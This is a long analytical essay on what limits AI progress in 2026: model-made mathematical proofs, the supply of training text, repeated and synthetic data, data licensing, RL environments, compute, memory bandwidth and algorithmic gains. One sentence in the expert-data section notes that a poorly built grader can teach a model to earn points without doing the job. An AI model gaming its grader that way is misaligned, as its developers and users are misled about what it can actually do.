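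Human history makes the absence a little less strange. People had accurate maps of the Atlantic coasts for centuries before anyone proposed a theory of continental drift, and bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace proposed natural selection. People can know two facts without thinking of them together, just as Tulving and Pearlstone's students could not recall many stored words without a cue.

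*LLM Daydreaming* attributes the lack of breakthroughs by language models to frozen weights and the absence of background thinking, the kind that gives people sudden insights while they are doing something else. The essay proposes a continuous process that picks pairs of concepts from memory, has one model look for a link between them and has a critic judge the result. This would take a lot of compute, because a million concepts make about 500 billion pairs. Nearly all of those pairs would be worthless, so the value of the method depends on how little compute the critic needs to reject bad ideas.

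The objection is consistent with at least two explanations. Models might have both pieces of knowledge needed for a discovery but never connect them, which is a failure of retrieval. Or they might connect them but lack the skill to turn a promising link into a result, which is a failure of reasoning. Models began to make discoveries in 2026, and how they did so gives some evidence about which failure had held them back.

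### What the proofs of 2026 reveal about retrieval

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid, scaled so that a distance shared by many pairs of points becomes one unit. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so each point away from the edges has 16 others at a distance of √65. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so the maximum number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

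The model replaced the grid with points from much larger number systems, in which a prime number such as 101 can break up into many factors. Combining these factors in different ways produces many numbers of size one, and each gives a step of unit distance from one point to another. OpenAI (2026) notes that specialists in algebraic number theory knew these tools well, but their connection to distances in a plane came as a great surprise. The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had not aimed it at this problem in particular.

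This is close to what Patel had asked for. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, trace the crucial ideas to three earlier lines of work in number theory. Mathematicians had already used similar number systems to design codes and pack spheres. The new step was to let the number system grow without limit in this problem, where earlier work had kept it fixed. In a record of the model's reasoning, the turning point is the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look."

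The example also supports the idea that limits on human knowledge had been holding back research, since few people master both fields. But limited knowledge was probably not the only obstacle, because most experts probably believed the conjecture and so had little reason to look for a counterexample.

More cases followed on October 6, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding his favourite technique in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes another of the released papers, a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region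 where they might have been. That paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

Other results required ideas that could not be retrieved from earlier work. On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It states that waves can focus very intensely, but only briefly. Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the models proved it in every dimension by introducing a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI released the proof with two other discoveries in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The models surely had to recall earlier work on waves, but the key step was to construct an equation that this work did not contain. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson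 (2026) likewise credits the 372 papers with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians have yet to absorb.

These proofs refute the strong form of the objection, that models cannot connect distant parts of what they have read. They also count against the diagnosis in *LLM Daydreaming*, because OpenAI does not attribute them to continual learning or background thinking. Models became better at using the knowledge they had, and a sudden growth in that knowledge does not seem to explain the change, because Li's measure of stored facts had moved so little.

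It is much harder to say whether the models became better at retrieving knowledge or at reasoning with it. A model that thinks for millions of tokens does both at once. It can recall a forgotten theorem, try it, and move on to another when it fails. Leech and colleagues put the average effort at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used some 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Part of the apparent improvement in recall may therefore come from using more compute to search. The Navier–Stokes case is also poor evidence of independent retrieval, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from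 his work with Levent Alpöge.

The failures are also hard to interpret. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get results on 372, and nothing published so far shows on which problems a model failed to recall the right mathematical tool and on which it recalled the tool but couldn't make it work. Researchers could test this by taking a model that fails on the unit distance problem and telling it only that infinite towers of number fields are relevant. The model was held back by recall if it then finds the proof, and by reasoning if it still fails.

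The proofs leave part of Patel's question unanswered as well. He imagined a mind that notices a cure, without being asked, because it happens to know two facts. In mathematics, people had already written down the open problems, and each one gave the models a precise target. A proof checker could also reject mistakes within minutes, whereas a proposed link between a drug and a disease may need years of trials. Models are now good at finding distant knowledge to answer a question they are given, but much less is known about how well they can come up with worthwhile questions themselves.

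## The view that AI is held back by the supply of data and access to it

Some researchers think that data is the main limit on AI, because a model can learn only from what somebody has recorded and made available. In mathematics, models can learn from centuries of published proofs, and a program can check each new one, but few other subjects have such full records or such reliable checks. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) quotes a remark attributed to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI: "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." Dario Amodei was less worried in 2023, when he put the chance that a lack of data would stall AI scaling at 10%.

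### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known forecast of when developers would use up the text that people have posted publicly, and later revised it with figures for 2024. They estimated the stock as follows:

tokens on the web = web pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

Google's index holds roughly 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index contains about 440 trillion tokens. All three figures are uncertain, and a simulation that varied them gave a middle estimate of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

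Much of this text is junk, so Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use only 10% to 40% of it. But developers can train on the same text several times, and the researchers counted this as multiplying its value by three to five. After both adjustments, the stock was equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. The largest known training datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, fast enough to reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The full forecast, which also allows for limits on the growth of compute, has a median year of 2028 for using up the stock and a range of 2026 to 2032.

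Published datasets have grown more slowly than the trend of 2.4-fold a year. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) reported 15.5 trillion. The largest recent figure is 33 trillion, from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). If the trend had continued, the largest datasets would have reached about 58 trillion tokens by 2026. Epoch AI has also published a faster estimate of past growth, 3.7-fold a year, and at that rate they would have grown well past 100 trillion.

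The slower growth has several possible explanations. The leading American companies mostly keep the size of their datasets secret, so the largest may be bigger than those publicly known. Developers have also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which needs less text. A shortage of good text is another possible cause. The usable stock might be as small as 50 trillion tokens, not counting repeated use, in which case DeepSeek has already trained on the equivalent of two-thirds of it. Dataset sizes alone can't show whether developers no longer need much more text or can't find it.

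The forecast depends much more on how fast demand grows than on the size of the stock. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives growth rates of about 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a higher compute estimate for leading language models, fivefold a year since 2020. A 3% increase adds about 15 trillion tokens a year before filtering, so over a few years the stock grows almost in a straight line. Efficient training increases model size and data together, so if compute grows fourfold a year, demand for data doubles every year, while supply takes about 23 years to double. If the web held four times as much text as Villalobos and colleagues estimate, it would last only two years longer.

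### Training on the same text again

A shortage of text matters because it sets a floor on a model's error. Researchers often describe this with the *Chinchilla law*, which a DeepMind team published in 2022:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here error measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the error that any model would still have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. With D fixed, even an infinitely large model can't get its error below E + B/D^β.

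The law assumes that a model sees each token once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, extended it to repeated text. They found that the first few repeats are worth nearly as much as new text, but that the value of further repeats fades:

effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

In this formula, U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* sets how slowly the value of those passes fades. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, fitted it to 500 training runs, with models equivalent in size to up to 1.9 billion parameters. They also tried *sparse training*, which keeps a share of the weights at zero and changes which ones during training. R* was 4.4 for ordinary training and about 6.9 when half the weights were zero. The table applies the formula to both values.

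| Passes over the text | Worth in unique text, ordinary training | Worth in unique text, sparse training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 4 | 3.2 times | 3.4 times |
| 16 | 5.3 times | 7.1 times |
| Unlimited | 5.4 times | 7.9 times |

Extra passes over the same text can harm a model, although the formula implies that they never do. Kim and Kotha's team trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, to imitate a future in which compute is plentiful and text is scarce. With the usual settings, too many passes made the models worse at predicting new text, because they had begun to memorise the training text. Larger models did not solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues also saw some runs get worse, but left most of them out when they fitted their formula.

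Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for this to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P × R × N/U

where P is another fitted constant. The harm from repetition therefore grows with the size of the model and shrinks as the amount of unique text grows. Hundreds of runs, with up to a billion parameters and 16 passes, showed that each extra pass did more harm than the one before.

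To test the formulas, they then trained the model that each one predicted would be best, using 500 million unique tokens and the same compute budget. *Perplexity* is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
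| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

A developer with little text and plenty of compute should therefore stop after a few passes over the text and train a bigger model. The right number of passes also depends on the training method, including how much it uses *weight decay*, which pulls the weights towards zero and makes memorising harder. Kim and colleagues found that their larger models needed about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay. With that adjusted, the best number of passes was 16 for models of up to 300 million parameters and eight for those of 600 million and 1.4 billion, and larger models again did better than smaller ones.

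Training several models separately and averaging their predictions brought further gains. With unlimited compute, the best combination of methods tested would match the standard approach with 5.17 times less text. A single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the benefit of averaging and took little compute to run.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a smaller gain from hiding random words in the training text. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters to predict the next token from both the full text and the text with gaps. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

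Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage instead of writing strictly from left to right, may be able to reuse training data many more times than ordinary models. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) predict that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could train on the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before it got worse. This would take around 7 × 10^25 operations, more than outsiders estimate for GPT-4. But Xu and colleagues found that much of the apparent advantage of diffusion came from weak settings for the ordinary models used as a comparison. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model had a lower error than an ordinary one (3.60 against 3.88), but with strong weight decay the ordinary model did slightly better (3.42 against 3.48).

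These experiments show that compute can partly replace text, as in the middle row of the earlier table on substitution. How long this would delay a shortage depends on how fast demand grows. If the need for text doubles every year, a fivefold saving would delay the shortage by a little over two years. It's uncertain whether the saving would be as large for leading models, since DeepSeek trained on more than 100,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues used in their main experiment.

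### Synthetic data and model collapse

Developers can also have models write new training text. The best-known danger is *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of human writing. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare bird, and a model trained on these documents writes 1,000 new ones, each with the same chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird. A second model trained only on the new documents would then have no information about it, and neither would its successors. Over many generations, common facts and styles replace rare ones.

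In *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before. The quality of the text fell with each generation, but it fell much less when they kept just 10% of the original human text in every round.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) explains why keeping old data helps, using a simple statistical model that fits a line to noisy points. If each generation's data replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the error after ten rounds is ten times the original. If new data is added to the old, the second round adds at most a quarter as much error as the first, the third at most a ninth, and so on. The total never exceeds about 1.64 times the original, however many rounds there are. The worst forms of collapse happen when old data is discarded, but developers normally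 keep their human text and have little reason to discard it.

Most synthetic text in pretraining now consists of rewrites, in which a model turns a human document into a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested whether this helps when the rewriting model knows no more than the documents contain. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on a fixed set of 5 billion tokens. The rewriting model was the same size and was trained on the same text, plus only 1,000 examples from a stronger model.

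At every model size, adding rewrites worked better than repeating the original text. The 3-billion-parameter model began to get worse after three passes over the original text alone. The best share of rewrites rose with the compute budget, from 13% when the budget covered three passes to 71% when it covered 24. On general questions, however, the original text alone worked better until the budget exceeded six passes.

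A rewrite contains no new facts, so the gain must come from the model learning more from the facts in the original. For example, rewrites may help with reversed questions, because a question-and-answer version can state a fact in the direction the article left out.

Yu and Xiong went further by training the rewriting model to produce text that taught their main model something it had not yet learned. They gave models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters 5% to 15% of the text that efficient training requires. Rewriting this text made it worth 3.4 to 8.6 times as much as repeating it did. The 2-billion-parameter model even beat one trained on an equal amount of unique human text.

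Special training raised the share of the rewriting model's questions and answers that were faithful to the source from 35% to 96%. When Yu and Xiong stopped rewarding faithfulness in one experiment, the method closed only 39% of the gap between repeated and unique text, down from 79%. Some outside knowledge may still have leaked in, because the rewriting model had already trained on far more text than the main model was allowed to train on.

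Rewriting can also ease a shortage of high-quality text. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its developers took about 84 billion tokens of web text with little educational value and had another model rewrite them in the style of textbooks or blogs. Training on the rewritten text worked as well as training on text that was better to begin with. A model trained on rewrites need not be worse than the model that wrote them. In another experiment by Roberts and colleagues, a model whose training data was 32% rewrites predicted text better than the rewriting model did on 10 of 16 kinds of text, with a tenth of the training compute.

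Developers already use the method on a huge scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes models trained on up to 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion of the training tokens were synthetic, and nobody had checked most of the mathematical solutions or run most of the code. The team considered variety the main constraint, because a model that writes trillions of tokens easily falls into a few repetitive patterns, so they tolerated some errors rather than discard unusual examples.

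The quantity of general text does not look like the main limit in 2026 by the test for a binding constraint. Doubling it would help, but so would larger models and more compute for rewriting text. This argument is weaker for skills that the original text does not show. In mathematics and programming, a model can create examples of skill beyond anything in its training text by attempting new problems and keeping the answers that pass a check. Without a reliable check, synthetic data mostly helps models make better use of what people have already recorded.

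### Text that developers may not use

Many existing records are not open to developers. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms together hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and that messaging apps together hold about the same number. Adding a high estimate for the open web would bring the total to 3 quadrillion. Using all this data would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly. It would also seriously violate users' privacy, and no single company controls all of the data.

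Parts of the open web are also becoming off limits to crawlers. Site owners can tell crawlers to stay away in a robots.txt file or forbid them in the site's terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. In a single year, robots.txt files put at least 5% of the whole collection off limits, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of the collection. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

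*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without text from sites that objected. Leaving out that text hardly changed the models' general knowledge, probably because many other sites repeat the same facts. But excluding major publishers lowered performance in specialised fields such as biomedical research, where fewer substitutes exist.

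Copyright law has so far raised costs more than it has cut off supply. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case, mainly because the authors suing Meta had offered too little evidence that training harmed their sales. Neither trial-court ruling binds other courts.

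At the settlement price of $3,000 for a book of 100,000 words, a training set of ten trillion tokens would cost more than $200 billion. But under Alsup's ruling a developer could buy and scan an ordinary copy for a few dollars. Licences for continuing access are also affordable for large companies. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year.

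Newer developers can still get a lot of text without negotiating for it. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from a collection publicly released by the chip company NVIDIA. Its most recent data dates from March 2026. Some developers also train on the output of stronger models, which can save a smaller company several times its compute, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicitly training on the output of its models.

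Lack of access is more likely to hold AI back when the data are records of everyday work that companies guard, such as a bank's credit files or an engineering firm's failed designs, which have few public equivalents. AI companies also have commercial reasons not to train on such records. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have promised business customers that, by default, they will not train on their data. An outside researcher can measure the value of a public website by leaving it out of a training run, but cannot run this test on records that no developer has.

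### Buying data from experts

When the data they need does not exist or is inaccessible, AI companies can pay people to make it. They buy small amounts of data that show a particular skill, because paying people to write general text in bulk would be impractical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and that their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

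One kind is the expert demonstration, such as a lawyer's marked-up contract with reasons for each change. Another is the *RL environment*, software in which a model can practise. A designer writes a task, supplies the tools a worker would have, and builds a grader that scores the result. An environment for accounting might contain a company's invoices and a spreadsheet program, with a grader that checks whether the accounts balance and whether the model has found a planted error. A demonstration provides one example, whereas a model can attempt an environment's tasks thousands of times and learn from each score. The expert therefore does the work once, and repeated practice requires more compute rather than more of the expert's time. But a poorly built grader can teach the model to earn points without doing the job, so the designer has to know the work well.

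AI companies' spending on outside data has risen over the past two years to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer, compared with tens of billions on compute. The companies also produce data internally, which by some guesses uses about 20% of their compute.

A company's spending is a rough test of which input matters more. A company that spends sensibly moves money towards whatever yields the most progress per dollar. In a simple economic model, each input's share of the budget then equals its elasticity, the percentage gain in progress from 1% more of that input. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on outside data and $30 billion on compute. Data's share is 9%, which would make compute about ten times as important. If a fifth of the compute is used to produce data, data's share rises to 27%. Neither figure is evidence that data is the binding constraint for such a company.

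This test can miss a shortage that money does not quickly relieve. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that a lack of human expertise severely limits the work. The company's environments train models to resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Designing good tasks takes skilled *red-teamers*, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and McIntyre said there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He also warned that trying to go too fast produces "slop". McIntyre has some interest in stressing how hard these environments are to make, since he sells them, but he is also well placed to know what limits his company.

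If he is right, doubling the budget would raise the experts' pay much more than the number of good environments. Spending would then understate how much an extra expert was worth. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects companies to get round such shortages, and told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". High pay attracts people to a field, but training a specialist can take years. Companies could get results sooner by having experts check model-drafted tasks, as long as the experts can spot a bad grader faster than they could write a good one.

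The shortage of experts also varies by field. A lack of red-teamers slows training in computer security but not in accounting, where experts are plentiful. A shortage can therefore limit a particular skill even when adding compute would do more to improve the model's overall abilities.

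## The view that computing power is the limit, and where past gains came from

The argument that compute is the main limit starts with how much AI companies spend on it. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Even so, Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

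Companies use chips to train models, test new ideas, generate synthetic text and practice attempts, and serve customers. A shortage could therefore slow progress even if no single training run needed more chips. For instance, researchers can't always save compute by testing ideas on small models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

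### What could stop training runs from growing

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The table shows the largest run that each of four possible limits would allow.

| Possible limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (operations) |
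|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, including images, video and audio | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Time for steps that must happen in sequence | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Latency matters because each training step can't start until the previous one finishes. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the benefit shrinks.

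Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. Its power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 5,000 times larger. More efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training would together cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would still need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together then used about 20 gigawatts on average.

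Developers could afford the electricity, which Epoch AI estimated would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. Construction time is a bigger problem. A new transmission line typically takes about ten years to build, and new power plants had recently waited five years on average to connect to the grid. However, the ranges in the table overlap so much that the limits could easily be reached in a different order. The lowest estimate for data is also too small for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

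Fourfold annual growth to 2 × 10^29 operations in 2030 implies roughly 8 × 10^26 in 2026. But Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that some took considerably less, and that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Other companies may therefore use more.

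backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. He guesses that a run the company has put off until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, around half of what the trend implies for that year.

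Epoch AI's forecast concerned what would be feasible, not what companies would choose to do, so these figures don't refute it. Anthropic could easily have afforded larger runs. An H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If it averages 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. The speed and the price are rough assumptions, but Anthropic now spends that much on compute in less than two days.

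If compute limits Anthropic's progress, it is probably because too little is available for the experiments that come before a final training run, or because paying customers need the same chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### The memory wall

A chip can also run short of memory speed long before it runs short of arithmetic. To write one token, a language model has to read every active weight from memory, and it has to read them all again for the next token. This sets a ceiling on its speed:

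tokens per second = bytes the memory can deliver per second ÷ bytes the model reads per token

A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and stores each parameter in one byte, has to read 100 gigabytes per token. If the chip's memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, each token takes at least 12.5 milliseconds, so one user can't get more than 80 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes far less time. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, or 200 billion, and an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on one-byte numbers, enough for 10,000 tokens a second. With a single user, the chip's arithmetic units would therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time, because of the mismatch between memory and arithmetic speed that engineers call the *memory wall*.

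Companies avoid much of this problem by serving many people at once. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to write the next token for every user, so in this example it could serve about 125 people before arithmetic became the limit. But the chip also has to read each user's cache of keys and values. With a cache like that of Llama 3 70B, a user with 100,000 tokens in the context window adds 33 gigabytes to every read. The table shows how this slows the model down, assuming everything fits in memory.

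| Users at once, each with 100,000 tokens in view | Cache like Llama 3 70B's | Compressed cache like DeepSeek-V3's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 tokens a second | 75 tokens a second |
| 20 | 11 tokens a second each | 33 tokens a second each |

Keeping the whole record of a job in the context window can make up for a model's lack of lasting memory, but it uses memory bandwidth as well as space. In this sense, a shortage of hardware is one reason AI systems have limited memory.

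Splitting a model across eight chips could raise the maximum speed for one user to 640 tokens a second, though the time the chips spend communicating would reduce this. A small model can also draft several tokens ahead for the large model to check in one pass. Memory capacity is a separate problem, because five trillion one-byte parameters, close to Li's central estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro, would fill more than 60 H100s before any memory was set aside for users' requests.

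The memory wall hardly affects pretraining, because the text already exists and the chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel. It slows reinforcement learning much more, because the model has to generate each attempt one token at a time. At 80 tokens a second, an attempt of a million tokens takes about three and a half hours. Buying more chips lets a company run more attempts at once, but each attempt takes just as long unless the chips read memory faster.

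AI chips use *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips packaged next to the processor. Epoch AI identified this memory and the packaging process as the main obstacles to making more AI chips. Processors were a smaller problem, because the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Manufacturers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they would make until 2026. They were on course to make two to three times as much in 2024 as in 2023, but largely by converting production lines for ordinary memory.

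One analyst firm forecast that the volume of high-bandwidth memory would grow 45% a year until 2028, and SK Hynix, the leading supplier, expected demand to grow 60% a year. At 45% a year, output would grow about 4.4-fold in four years, while the compute for the largest training runs would grow 256-fold at the rate Epoch AI considered. Better chips and longer runs could make up part of the difference. The rest would require the largest run to use a growing share of the world's chips, which can't continue for long.

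### Better text or better recipes

Developers can also get more from the chips they have. Researchers measure this with the *compute efficiency gain*, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same capability. If a new method needs 10^24 operations for what used to take 10^25, the gain is tenfold. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a total 22,000-fold gain in pretraining between 2012 and 2023. In a later review for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess was a tenfold gain per year when post-training is included, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

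The range is so wide partly because companies often keep their training compute secret. Ho also accepts the economist Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 22,000-fold estimate treats all companies as having equally good software at any given time. Correcting this could make the yearly rate up to nine times slower. Most of these studies also count everything except compute as "algorithmic progress", so they cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better text.

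The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that most past gains came from improvements in the training text. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 models have almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but perform far better. Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions that resemble the tests, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages.

His argument rests on experience in the field, not measurements. If he is right, some of the progress is also narrower than it looks, because training on text that resembles a test may not improve other skills as much. Ho considers it the best case for the importance of data but isn't sure the numbers support it. Some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic text or on other models' outputs and still found very fast progress.

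In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tried to measure the two contributions separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public dataset and a public training recipe, meaning a model design with its training algorithm and settings. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy question sets, most of them multiple choice. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The newest dataset came from crawls of the whole web, with a trained classifier selecting the text most likely to improve a model.

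With 10^19 operations of training, the newer datasets produced a 12.0-fold gain and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain, but their combined gain was smaller than the product of the two. A direct comparison of the 2019 dataset and recipe with the 2025 pair showed a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Fully independent gains would have multiplied to about 44-fold.

Patel and his co-author give several reasons for caution. Their largest runs used about two million times less compute than GPT-4. Small models have little capacity, so their performance depends heavily on the choice of text, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the rest. Many improvements in training recipes also kept the training of large models from breaking down, which has no effect on a small run. The test used easy questions in everyday English, which suit some datasets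 better than others. One collection from 2020 that included scientific papers, patents and computer code did worse than the older web pages, probably because it contained less text resembling the test.

Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same crawl of the web, so the gains came from choosing existing text more carefully. Developers can't improve a fixed collection for ever, but data's large contribution in the past doesn't mean that a shortage of it is holding AI back now. The experiment also left out expert demonstrations, synthetic text and reinforcement learning, which account for much of what companies now spend on data.

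### Gains that appear only at scale

Recipes may look unimportant in small experiments because their benefits grow with compute. An improvement might save only 10% of the compute in a small run but three-quarters in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* after failing to find most of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

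The researchers began by removing individual improvements from a small modern model. Most had each saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as one from before 2017, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, including better text, raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a gap of roughly 290-fold.

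Gundlach and colleagues then compared two designs at different scales. The older *LSTM* reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. The *transformer*, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use, can attend directly to earlier tokens. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

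They extended this pattern to larger models with a simple formula. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error shrinks in proportion to C^−a for the LSTM and C^−b for the transformer, where C is training compute. The efficiency gain is then

gain = k × C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant and C is the compute that the LSTM would use. If a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, as the experiments suggest, the gain keeps growing with compute even though nobody has invented anything new. The table gives the estimated gains at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023. The gains multiply, so the shares refer to the logarithm of the total.

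| Change | Estimated gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better text might account for part of the rest, since the table leaves it out.

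The second row also depends on data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. This counts as an algorithmic gain, but developers need more text to benefit from it.

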